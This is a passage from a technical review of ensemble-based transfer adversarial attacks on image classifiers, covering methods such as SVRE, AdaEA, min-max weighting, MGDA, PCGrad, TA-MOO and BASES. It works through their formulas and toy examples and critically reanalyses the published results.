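Other attacks had already used gradients computed at points other than the current image. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks Through Variance Tuning*, Wang and He (2021) adjusted each gradient using gradients from the neighbourhood of the previous image and reported much better transfer. Their "variance" is how much one model's gradient varies around an image, not how much models disagree, so the method works with a single surrogate. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (2021) is closer to SVRE's inner loop, but it lacks SVRG's correction. It attacks several sampled surrogates for a few steps, then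 takes a step on another surrogate held back as a stand-in for the unseen target.

Two control experiments would distinguish between the explanations. The first would use the exact ensemble gradient at the trial image in every inner step, which would eliminate the sampling error but keep the look-ahead. It would need 64 gradient evaluations per outer step, compared with SVRE's 36. If this attack did about as well as SVRE, the only benefit of the random draws and their correction would be looking ahead with fewer gradient evaluations. The second would keep the random draws but omit the correction, as Tang and colleagues later did in their attack, SMER, along with other changes. A large drop in success would show that the correction matters.

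Xiong and colleagues report neither control. They did give plain averaging as many gradient evaluations as SVRE, and SVRE still performed better, but the extra evaluations went into more outer steps rather than looking ahead. Their experiments support the complete procedure over plain averaging, at least for CNN surrogates and the targets they tried, but don't establish whether lower variance contributes to the improvement.

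## AdaEA: weighting models by how well their gradients transfer

Plain averaging gives every surrogate the same weight, and SVRE draws each one with the same probability. Chen and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because averaging can smooth away the part of one model's gradient that would have transferred. Their attack, AdaEA (adaptive ensemble attack), reweights the surrogates at every step and does not change the pixels where they disagree most.

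### The adversarial ratio

At the current image $x_t$, AdaEA computes each surrogate's gradient $g_i$ and takes a separate trial step along its sign. It then measures the loss of every surrogate on every trial image:

$$s_{k,i}=J_k\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_i),\,y\big)$$

This is the loss of surrogate $k$ after a step along the gradient of surrogate $i$. With four surrogates there are 16 such losses per step, each of which needs a forward pass. Dividing $s_{k,i}$ by $s_{k,k}$ compares the effect of surrogate $i$'s step on surrogate $k$ with the effect of $k$'s own step. The average over the other surrogates, multiplied by a scale factor $\beta$, is the adversarial ratio, and a softmax turns the ratios into weights:

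$$\rho_i=\frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}$$

The weights apply to the logits, so the attack follows the gradient of the loss at $\sum_k w_k l_k(x)$.

Take three surrogates, where A and B are CNNs and C is a ViT, with these invented losses:

| Loss measured on | Step along A's gradient | Step along B's gradient | Step along C's gradient |
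|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The step along A's gradient brings B's loss to 1.5, compared with 2.5 for B's own step, a ratio of 0.6. Its ratio on C is 0.4, so A's average is 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.55 for B and 0.70 for C. The scale factor determines how much these differences matter:

| $\beta$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
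|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With $\beta=1$ the result is close to plain averaging. Chen and colleagues use $\beta=10$, which gives a surrogate 2.7 times the weight of another if its average is 0.1 higher, and 7.4 times if it is 0.2 higher.

A linear approximation shows what the ratio measures. If $L_k$ is the loss of surrogate $k$ before the trial step, then

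$$\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}\approx\frac{L_k+\alpha\,g_k\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_i)}{L_k+\alpha\,\|g_k\|_1}$$

While $L_k$ is close to zero, the ratio depends on how well the two gradients agree, and the largest weight goes to the surrogate whose gradient agrees best with the others. Later in the attack, the loss surrogate $k$ already had can dominate both the numerator and the denominator.

This can produce very unequal weights even when no step transfers between surrogates. Suppose three of four surrogates are already fooled, and each has a loss of 8, which its own step raises to 9. The fourth has a loss of 0.5, which its own step raises to 1.5, and no step affects any other surrogate. The average ratio is 0.89 for the fourth surrogate and 0.70 for each of the others, because the fourth surrogate's low ratio of 0.33 enters their averages but not its own. With $\beta=10$, the fourth surrogate gets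 a weight of 0.68. This weight does not reflect transfer, though favoring a surrogate that the attack has not yet fooled may well be useful. Subtracting $L_k$ from both losses would remove the effect with almost no extra computation.

The formula also leaves out clipping. Chen and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255, so a colour value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps. After that, a trial step can push the value past the limit, and the measured losses then partly reflect changes that clipping would remove from the real image.

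### The disparity-reduced filter

The other part of AdaEA works on individual pixels. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient has three entries, one per colour channel, which form a short vector. The filter computes the cosine between these vectors for every pair of surrogates and averages the results. Where the mean cosine is at or below a threshold $\eta=-0.3$, it sets all three entries of the ensemble gradient to zero. (The published formula for the mask uses the average for a single surrogate, but the text describes the mean over all of them.)

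Here are two pixels from the example with surrogates A, B and C:

| | A | B | C | Mean cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −2, 1) | 0.44 | kept |
| Pixel 2 | (2, 1, 2) | (1, −2, −2) | (−2, 2, −1) | −0.44 | removed |

Applying the weights 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74 directly to these gradients shows the effect on the image, though it only approximates the weighting of logits. At pixel 1, plain averaging would raise all three colour values. The weighted gradient is about (1.8, −1.0, 1.3), so AdaEA lowers the green value instead, following surrogate C. At pixel 2, the weighted gradient is about (−1.1, 1.2, −0.9), again with the signs of C's gradient, but the filter sets it to zero. The filter ignores the weights, so it can discard a pixel even when the weighting lets one surrogate determine the direction. It also ignores gradient length, so a surrogate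 whose output barely depends on a pixel counts as much as one that is very sensitive to it.

With I-FGSM, a pixel whose gradient is zero does not change in that step, but with MI-FGSM it still can, because the running sum includes earlier gradients.

How strict the threshold is depends on the number of surrogates. If $u_k$ is surrogate $k$'s vector at a pixel, scaled to length 1, and $d$ is the mean cosine, then

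$$\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\Big\|_2^2=K+K(K-1)\,d\ \ge\ 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\ \ge\ -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Unlike two vectors, four cannot all point in opposite directions from one another. The table shows the share of pixels that a threshold of −0.3 would remove if the surrogates were unrelated. One column assumes that each vector points in a random direction. The other assumes that the three colours always change together, so each surrogate's vector points at random towards either brighter or darker.

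| Surrogates | Lowest possible mean cosine | Removed, random directions | Removed, colours move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 22% | 75% |
| 4 | −0.33 | 3.5% | 37.5% |

Chen and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\beta$ in experiments with two surrogates, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, then used the same values with four. A threshold that works well for two surrogates may not suit four, because with four it lies just above the lowest possible value. The filter could then remove between a few per cent and more than a third of the pixels, depending on how strongly the colour channels of real gradients are correlated.

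### What the surrogates reveal about an unseen target

In the adversarial ratio, each surrogate in turn stands in for the target, much as held-out data stands in for new data in cross-validation. Gu and colleagues describe a transfer measure from Liang and others that has nearly the same form. It divides how much the target's output changes under a perturbation made on the surrogate by how much it changes under one made on the target itself. Computing it requires full access to the target, which the attacker lacks, so AdaEA uses the other surrogates instead.

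The estimate is informative only if the target resembles the surrogates that stand in for it. It can be badly wrong with an ensemble of three similar CNNs and one ViT. Suppose a step along one CNN's gradient has a ratio of 0.8 on each of the other CNNs, and every ratio between a CNN and the ViT is 0.4. The averages are then 0.67 for each CNN and 0.40 for the ViT. With $\beta=10$, the ViT's weight falls to 2%, compared with 25% under plain averaging. This weighting might work well against another CNN and poorly against another ViT, but the attacker cannot tell from the surrogates' losses which kind of target they face.

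However, in Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, attacks transferred better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. Plain averaging over three ViTs fooled CNN targets on 36.67% of images, while plain averaging over three CNNs fooled ViT targets on 10.75%. If the ViT's step in the example had a ratio of 0.7 on each CNN and nothing else changed, the ViT's weight would be 32%. AdaEA can therefore favour a ViT even when CNNs outnumber it.

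A ratio measured after one small step is also weak evidence about the image after twenty steps. More generally, *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) compared ensemble-based transfer attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that existing methods fail to generalise to the harder settings.

### Results by data set and target

Chen and colleagues used two CNNs, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, and two small ViTs, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny, as surrogates. The targets were four CNNs (ResNet-50, a wide ResNet and two versions of BiT) and four ViTs (ViT-Base, DeiT-Base, Swin-Base and Swin-Small). The base attack was I-FGSM with 20 iterations and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Besides ImageNet, they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

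Averaged over the eight targets, AdaEA beat plain averaging by 18.53 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7.34 on CIFAR-100 and 2.98 on ImageNet. (SVRE gained 2.82, 2.47 and 0.01 points in the same tests, with only four inner steps.) Splitting the averages by family shows where the gains lie:

| Data set | Targets | Plain averaging → AdaEA | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | four CNNs | 29.2 → 40.5% | 16% |
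| CIFAR-10 | four ViTs | 23.9 → 49.7% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | four CNNs | 63.4 → 66.5% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | four ViTs | 64.1 → 75.7% | 32% |
| ImageNet | four CNNs | 54.0 → 55.0% | 2% |
| ImageNet | four ViTs | 38.7 → 43.7% | 8% |

The smaller gain on CIFAR-100 is partly a ceiling effect. Plain averaging already succeeds on nearly two thirds of the images there, and against ViTs, AdaEA removes about the same share of the remaining failures as it does on CIFAR-10. A ceiling effect does not explain the small gain on ImageNet, where plain averaging fails on more than half of the images and AdaEA succeeds on few of those. On ResNet-50, the success rate rose only from 52.90% to 53.10%.

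The CIFAR and ImageNet models may differ in how they were trained. Chen and colleagues' released code takes its ImageNet models from TIMM, a public library of pretrained networks, but its CIFAR models from a download they provide themselves. If the CIFAR surrogates and targets share one training recipe, the small ViTs may share more weaknesses with the large ones, and moving weight towards the small ViTs would then help more. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Large gains are also possible on ImageNet photographs. Tang and colleagues later reran AdaEA with the same four surrogates on ImageNet-type images at 16/255 and found a large advantage over plain averaging with I-FGSM, but only a small one with MI-FGSM.

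On CIFAR-10, AdaEA also improved other base attacks. For these tests, Chen and colleagues replaced Swin-Small with Swin-Tiny among the targets. AdaEA raised the average success rate from 12.77% to 36.89% with FGSM, from 37.07% to 54.81% with MI-FGSM, and from 72.44% to 80.32% with DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image. The gain in percentage points is smaller for stronger base attacks, but AdaEA removes between 25% and 29% of the failures each time. FGSM has only one step, so the gain there must come entirely from the weights and the filter at the original image. That gain is already larger on ViTs (from 10.3% to 41.0%) than on CNNs (from 15.2% to 32.8%).

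AdaEA barely helps against adversarially trained CNNs. With I-FGSM, the average rate rose from 0.59% to 0.85%, and even with DI²-FGSM it reached only 2.42%. Chen and colleagues label these figures robust accuracy, which would mean the share of images that the target still classifies correctly, but they treat higher values as better, so the figures are presumably attack success rates. They attribute the difficulty to the surrogates having completely different architectures from the targets. The method did better against six defences that transform the input, where the average rate with I-FGSM rose from 38.27% to 46.17%. The rate for one of the six, the compression network ComDefend, was about 84% under every attack they tried, so the defence itself may have caused most of those errors.

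### The weights and the filter separately

Chen and colleagues also tested each part of AdaEA alone, with the default four surrogates:

| Method | CNN targets | ViT targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 29.96% | 23.94% | 27.29% |
| With the weights only | 39.48% | 40.18% | 39.79% |
| With the filter only | 38.31% | 47.57% | 42.42% |
| With both | 40.85% | 49.69% | 44.78% |

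The last column differs slightly from the CIFAR-10 averages above and is consistent with an average over nine targets, five CNNs and four ViTs. The gain from 27.29% to 44.78% is 17.49 points, but the paper reports 22.4, which is exactly 49.69 minus 27.29. Someone probably subtracted the plain-averaging rate for all targets from AdaEA's rate on ViTs.

The gains from the two parts largely overlap. The weights alone add 12.50 points and the filter alone adds 15.13, but adding the weights to the filter gains only 2.36 points more. The adversarial-ratio weights, which give the method its name and need the extra forward passes, therefore help less than the filter in this test.

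The filter's large effect is also surprising because the filter adds no information about any model and only keeps some pixels from changing at each step. If it excludes the pixels where the surrogates' disagreement would have done harm, the result supports Chen and colleagues' view that reducing disparity helps. But an attack might also benefit from changing fewer pixels at each step, regardless of which ones. Excluding the same number of pixels at random would distinguish these explanations, but the published ablation does not include that test.

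### Less disagreement or more weight on ViTs

Larger values of $\beta$ improved transfer to ViTs but reduced transfer to CNNs. Chen and colleagues concluded that a larger $\beta$ increases the focus on the ViT surrogates' gradients. They chose $\beta = 10$ because average transfer over all targets peaked there. Raising the filter's threshold also produced large gains on ViTs and a slight loss on CNNs. The best settings therefore depend on how many of the targets are ViTs, which an attacker with unseen targets does not know.

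If AdaEA did nothing but favour ViTs, its benefit should disappear when every surrogate belongs to the same family. Chen and colleagues tested two such ensembles and six mixed ones on CIFAR-10, with three CNN and three ViT targets. The table gives both single-family ensembles and three of the mixed ones:

| Surrogates | CNN targets: plain averaging → AdaEA | ViT targets: plain averaging → AdaEA |
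|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50 | 50.92 → 56.79% | 10.75 → 13.58% |
| ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny, Swin-Tiny | 36.67 → 36.53% | 69.79 → 72.74% |
| ResNet-18 and the same three ViTs | 43.76 → 49.66% | 54.49 → 72.83% |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny | 31.63 → 42.87% | 24.39 → 50.96% |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50, ViT-Tiny | 57.32 → 63.82% | 22.45 → 30.56% |

With three CNNs as surrogates, AdaEA still gained 5.87 points on CNN targets, so favoring ViTs cannot be its only benefit. With three ViTs, it gained nothing on CNN targets, and its rate on ResNet-50 fell from 52.70% to 50.14%. Its gains were largest with ensembles that mixed CNNs and ViTs, especially on ViT targets.

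Adding ResNet-18 to the three ViTs lowered success on ViT targets by 15 points under plain averaging. Under AdaEA, success on ViT targets barely changed (72.74% without ResNet-18 and 72.83% with it), while success on CNN targets rose from 36.53% to 49.66%. The rise on CNN targets shows that AdaEA still made some use of ResNet-18. It handled the disagreement between the two families well, keeping most of what each contributed.

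The comparison does not show how much of this is due to the weights. In the ablation, the filter alone raised success on ViT targets by 23.63 points, more than the weights did, although it is not designed to favour any surrogate. It may help on ViT targets by blocking changes at pixels where the surrogates' gradients disagree and the larger CNN gradients would otherwise decide the direction. The starting loss could also lead the weights to favour the small ViTs simply because plain averaging takes longer to fool them. In the main paper, Chen and colleagues report success rates but not each surrogate's weights.

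The choice of surrogates can matter as much as the method. With plain averaging, replacing Inception-v3 with Swin-Tiny in the default ensemble raised success from 31.63% to 43.76% on CNN targets and from 24.39% to 54.49% on ViT targets, slightly more than AdaEA achieved with the default ensemble. Much of the gain on ViTs came from Swin-Small, a close relative of the new surrogate, and AdaEA did better on ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. Comparing AdaEA with fixed weights that always favour the ViTs would test more directly whether the weights need to adapt to each image, but Chen and colleagues compared it only with plain averaging and SVRE.

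## Weights set by optimisation: the hardest surrogate, a shared direction, the target's answers

AdaEA computes its weights with a plausible formula, but the formula is not derived from a stated optimisation problem. Other attacks start with an objective and derive the weights from it. The objective can be to fool the hardest surrogate, to find a step that raises every surrogate's loss, or to fool the target itself if the attacker can query it.

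### The hardest surrogate

Plain averaging can reach a high average loss while one surrogate still gives the right label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, which later appeared as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), raise the lowest loss instead of the average. With $J_k$ as the loss of surrogate $k$, their attack solves

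$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \min_{w\in\Delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k J_k(x^{adv},y)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. They write the same problem with the signs reversed, hence "min-max".

Without the second term, the inner minimum would put all the weight on the surrogate with the lowest loss. The attack would switch to another surrogate whenever that one fell behind, which makes the procedure unstable. The second term is a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. As $\gamma$ grows, the attack approaches plain averaging, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the hardest surrogate counts. For fixed losses with mean $\bar J$, the best weights are

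$$w_k=\frac1K+\frac{\bar J-J_k}{\gamma}$$

as long as none of them comes out negative. Four surrogates with invented losses show the effect of $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Loss 2.0 | Loss 2.0 | Loss 1.0 | Loss 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Putting these weights back into the objective gives

$$\bar J-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k-\bar J)^2$$

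so the attack maximises the average loss minus a charge for the spread of the losses. This is a kind of variance reduction, but it concerns how far the attack has got on each surrogate. The surrogates' gradients may still point in any directions.

The algorithm does not solve the inner problem fully at each step. It alternates between one gradient step on the image, using the current weights, and one step on the weights:

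$$w\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{Proj}_\Delta\Big(w-\beta\big[J(x^{adv})+\gamma\,(w-\tfrac1K)\big]\Big)$$

Here $J(x^{adv})$ is the list of the surrogates' losses. The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and replaces negative results with zero, with the number chosen so that the weights again add up to 1. The forward passes for the next image step also supply these losses, so the attack needs no more gradient evaluations than plain averaging.

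The weights move slowly. With the paper's settings of $\beta=1/50$ and $\gamma=3$, the first update in the example changes the weights from 0.25 each to 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. If the losses stayed fixed, ten updates would cover 46% of the distance to the weights in the table, and fifty would cover 95%, so an attack with the usual ten steps would need a larger $\beta$ to benefit fully. Wang and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, the procedure converges to a stationary point at a rate proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of iterations.

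They tested it on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, with four classifiers and 50 iterations. With perturbations limited to 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 48.17% of images fooled all four classifiers under equal weights and 90.16% did under min-max weights. Equal weights fooled classifiers A and B almost every time, but C and D on only 58.90% and 64.97% of images. Min-max weights raised the rates on C and D to 92.61% and 94.19%, while the rates on A and B fell by 1.42 and 0.30 points. The weight of D rose to 0.45, then fell to about 0.3 once the attack had made progress on it.

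The gains were smaller, between 8 and 26 points, under three other ways of limiting the change to the image. The paper reports average relative improvements of 40.79% on MNIST and 17.48% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST average is 24 in percentage points. All these figures are for classifiers the attacker has full access to. They show that the method fools a known group of models more evenly, which does not necessarily help against a model outside the group.

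### A step that raises every loss

The min-max weights depend on the size of each loss, not on the directions of the gradients. Multi-objective optimisation uses those directions to find a step that improves several objectives together. Researchers have used it mostly to train one network on several tasks.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) comes from Désidéri (2012), and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It considers every weighted average of the gradients with non-negative weights that add up to 1. These averages form the convex hull of the gradients, which for two gradients is the line segment between their tips. MGDA takes the shortest vector in the hull:

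$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k g_k\Big\|_2^2,\qquad d=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^*\,g_k$$

Because $d$ is the shortest, moving from it towards any gradient $g_k$ cannot make it shorter. This means that $(g_k-d)\cdot d\ge 0$, and so

$$g_k\cdot d\ \ge\ \|d\|_2^2\qquad\text{for every }k$$

If $d$ is nonzero, a small step along it therefore raises every loss, and raises the losses of all surrogates with positive weight at the same rate. Among directions of equal length, $d$ also gives the largest improvement to the objective that improves least, which is how *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) introduces the method. If $d$ is zero, no direction improves all the objectives to first order, and MGDA stops, as *A Simple General Approach to Balance Task Difficulty in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) explains.

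Gradient projection, or PCGrad, changes the gradients before averaging them. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, check each pair of gradients for conflict (a negative dot product). If $g_i$ conflicts with $g_j$, PCGrad removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i\ \leftarrow\ g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|_2^2}\,g_j$$

PCGrad changes only gradients that conflict. With more than two gradients, the result depends on the order of the projections, so PCGrad uses a random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step and notes that the method's convergence proof covers only two tasks.

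Take two conflicting gradients of very different lengths:

$$g_1=(7,\,1),\qquad g_2=(-1,\,1)$$

The gradients $g_1=(7,1)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$ have a dot product of −6 and a cosine of −0.6. The segment between their tips is horizontal, so its closest point to the origin is $(0,1)$. MGDA reaches this point by weighting $g_1$ by 1/8 and $g_2$ by 7/8. PCGrad changes $g_1$ to $(7,1)+3\,(-1,1)=(4,4)$ and $g_2$ to $(-1,1)+0.12\,(7,1)=(-0.16,\ 1.12)$, then averages the two.

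| Method | Direction | Rise in loss 1 per unit of length | Rise in loss 2 per unit of length | Sign of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (3, 1) | 6.96 | −0.63 | (1, 1) |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | (0, 1) |
| PCGrad | (1.92, 2.56) | 5.00 | 0.20 | (1, 1) |

Plain averaging lowers the second loss. MGDA raises both losses equally but gives up most of the possible increase in the first. PCGrad raises both and keeps most of that increase.

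With sign steps, only the last column matters. Plain averaging and PCGrad take the same step, which leaves the second loss unchanged to first order. MGDA's step raises both losses, but only because its first entry is exactly zero. If a slightly inaccurate solution made that entry −0.01, the sign step would be $(-1,1)$, which would lower the first loss at a rate of 6 and raise the second at a rate of 2. MGDA tends to leave small entries like this wherever strong gradients cancel.

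MGDA tends to favour shorter gradients even when the gradients don't conflict. If two gradients point the same way and have lengths 3 and 1, the shortest vector in the hull is the shorter gradient, which gets all the weight. For orthogonal gradients, the weights are proportional to $1/\|g_k\|_2^2$, so a gradient a seventh as long as another gets 49 times as much weight. The extra weight is useful when the short gradient belongs to a surrogate that is still confident in the true label, but a gradient can also be short because the surrogate's loss is flatter, including when the image already fools that surrogate.

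### Surrogates that the image already fools

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, found that this second case makes MGDA work poorly in practice. They attacked an ensemble of four CNNs on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet), all adversarially trained because attacks on ordinary CIFAR models succeed too easily for a useful comparison. EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.29 to 7.35 for the others, and MGDA gave it an average weight of 0.53. As a result, the images fooled EfficientNet 56.11% of the time but GoogLeNet only 37.05%. In a run with a different loss function, EfficientNet's loss kept rising after about the tenth iteration while the other three models' losses fell.

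Exact MGDA might have produced even more lopsided weights. The cosines between the four networks' gradients averaged between 0.34 and 0.44. With those cosines and the average gradient lengths, the shortest vector in the hull is EfficientNet's gradient, with a weight of 1. EfficientNet's weight was lower, at 0.53, partly because lengths and cosines vary between images. Bui and colleagues also use an approximate solver that starts from equal weights and takes ten small steps per iteration. They acknowledge that it handles extreme cases badly, so their results do not show how well exact MGDA would perform.

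The underlying problem is that MGDA tries to raise every loss, even though raising the loss of a model that already gives a wrong label achieves nothing more on that model. Their correction, TA-MOO (task-oriented multi-objective optimisation), checks at each step which surrogates the image fools. If it fools $s$ of the $K$ surrogates, numbered 1 to $s$, the weights minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kg_k\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\left[\sum_{k=1}^{s}w_k^2+\frac{1}{K-s}\Big(1-\sum_{k=s+1}^{K}w_k\Big)^2\right]$$

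The bracket is zero only if the surrogates already fooled have no weight. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary MGDA, and with a very large $\lambda$ it applies MGDA only to the surrogates not yet fooled. The penalty is also zero while the image fools no surrogate, so at that stage a short gradient can dominate as before.

In the two-gradient example, suppose the image already fools surrogate 2. With $\lambda=100$, the value Bui and colleagues chose, the weight of surrogate 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.21, and the direction changes from $(0,1)$ to about $(5.3,\ 1)$. This raises the first loss much faster but lowers the second, so MGDA's guarantee that every loss rises no longer holds. If surrogate 2 predicts the true label again, the penalty on its weight disappears.

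The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255. The last column covers an ensemble of four separately trained ResNet-18s, for which the paper does not report min-max weights.

| Weights | Fools all four architectures | Average over the four | Fools all four ResNet-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.21% | 48.34% | 28.17% |
| Min-max | 35.75% | 51.56% | not reported |
| MGDA | 25.16% | 44.76% | 32.50% |
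| PCGrad | 28.25% | 48.28% | 28.30% |
| TA-MOO | 38.01% | 51.10% | 41.01% |

MGDA did worse than equal weights with four architectures but better with four ResNet-18s, whose gradients had similar lengths. This supports the explanation based on gradient length. In both ensembles, TA-MOO had the highest rate of fooling all models. On the four architectures, it led equal weights by 9.80 points, far more than the variation between five random seeds, which was below half a point.

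The average success rate, however, rose by only 2.76 points. TA-MOO mainly concentrated its successes on the same images, so an image that fooled one network more often fooled all four. This helps an attacker who needs to fool every network in a known ensemble. For an attacker with one unseen target, the average success rate is probably the better guide, and min-max weights did slightly better than TA-MOO on that measure.

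PCGrad scored almost exactly the same as equal weights because few pairs of gradients conflict when their cosines are around 0.4, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Bui and colleagues conclude that unequal gradient lengths are the real difficulty in this setting. Liu and colleagues measured much lower cosines, between 0.01 and 0.04, for ordinary ImageNet networks, so conflicts may be more common there. But PCGrad can make a real difference only when gradients strongly oppose each other. At a cosine of −0.02, the projection removes a component only 2% as long as the gradient itself.

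Reweighting helps more when the ensemble contains one model that is very easy to fool. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Bui and colleagues combined two adversarially trained ResNets with an ordinary ResNet-50. With equal weights, the attack fooled the ordinary network on 99.78% of images but all three networks on only 34.24%. MGDA raised the second figure to 44.76% and TA-MOO to 49.46%, with no loss on the ordinary network. When the third network was adversarially trained too, equal weights reached 48.58% and TA-MOO 49.80%. The equal-weight attack therefore seems to have done worse on the mixed ensemble almost entirely because it spent effort on the easy network. For targeted attacks, TA-MOO gained less than half a percentage point with either ensemble.

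With four surrogates, all these attacks evaluate four gradients per step, but generating one adversarial CIFAR-10 image took 640 milliseconds with equal weights, 1,540 with min-max weights and 1,960 with TA-MOO. Bui and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed.

### From known models to others

The same paper includes a test of transfer. It crafts images on ResNet-18, MobileNet and EfficientNet, then tries them on other groups of three networks, again counting only images that fool every member:

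| Networks to fool | Equal | Min-max | MGDA | TA-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three surrogates | 31.73% | 40.01% | 35.20% | 40.97% |
| ResNet-18, VGG-16, WideResNet | 25.03% | 23.75% | 24.25% | 25.13% |
| EfficientNet, VGG-16, WideResNet | 22.13% | 22.39% | 22.94% | 23.59% |
| MobileNet, VGG-16, WideResNet | 22.73% | 23.34% | 23.76% | 24.38% |

Most of this advantage disappears outside the surrogates, although Bui and colleagues present the result as evidence of better transfer. TA-MOO's lead over equal weights shrinks from 9.24 points on the surrogates to between 0.10 and 1.65 on the three other groups. Min-max weights gained more than 8 points on the surrogates, but lost 1.28 points on one of the other groups and gained less than a point on the other two. MGDA transferred slightly better than min-max weights to all three groups, although it had done nearly 5 points worse on the surrogates.

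Even these small gains may overstate how well the attack transfers. Each of the three groups includes one of the surrogates, so an attack that fools that surrogate more often can score higher without doing better on VGG-16 or WideResNet. The paper includes no test on a group of only unseen networks.

There is no general reason why giving more weight to the hardest surrogate should help against an unseen target. That surrogate may resist for reasons peculiar to it, such as an unusual architecture or adversarial training. The extra weight helps if the target shares those traits, but if the target is an ordinary network, the attack uses part of its limited change to the image on a difficulty that the target does not pose. A low loss is also not a reliable sign of resistance. Bui and colleagues compared different architectures and found no clear relation between the usual cross-entropy loss and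 the success rate.

### Searching the weights with the target's answers

Min-max weights respond to the surrogates' losses, MGDA to the lengths and directions of their gradients, and TA-MOO also to which surrogates the image already fools. None of them uses any information about the target. BASES (blackbox attacks via surrogate ensemble search), which Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, introduced, makes the target's own loss the objective:

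$$\min_{w\in\Delta}\ L_{target}\big(x^{adv}(w)\big)$$

Here $x^{adv}(w)$ is the image that an ordinary ensemble attack produces with weights $w$. For a targeted attack, $L_{target}$ is the highest score the target model gives to any label other than the one the attacker wants, minus its score for the wanted label. The attack succeeds when $L_{target}$ is negative. The attacker must therefore see the target model's scores as well as its final label.

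The inner attack takes ten sign steps on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses and needs no queries. The outer search adjusts the weights:

1. Craft an image with equal weights and send it to the target. Stop if it succeeds.
2. Choose one surrogate. Make one set of weights in which its weight is higher by $\eta$ and another in which it is lower by $\eta$, and rescale both so that they add up to 1.
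3. Run the inner attack with each set, and send both images to the target.
4. Keep the weights and the image with the lower target loss, then return to step 2 with another surrogate. Stop at the first success or after 50 queries.

The attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, so they must query the target to test each search direction. Testing a small increase and a small decrease takes two queries per dimension, or about 300,000 for the colour values of a 224 by 224 image but only 40 for 20 surrogate weights. Other query attacks also shrink the search space, but by less. The table below includes TREMBA, which searches the 1,568 inputs of a trained image generator, and GFCS, which follows the gradient of one surrogate at a time and falls back on a search in 1,000 dimensions.

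A small search space is useful only if it contains images that fool the target. BASES depends on its surrogates for such images, since every image it tries is an attack on all of them. Cai and colleagues used 20 ImageNet networks, 19 CNNs and one ViT, and tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Each entry gives the success rate and the mean number of target queries.

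| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 95.9%, 3.0 queries | 99.4%, 1.8 queries | 99.7%, 1.8 queries |
| TREMBA | 89.2%, 92 queries | 90.5%, 70 queries | 85.1%, 100 queries |
| GFCS | 89.1%, 101 queries | 95.2%, 76 queries | 92.9%, 86 queries |

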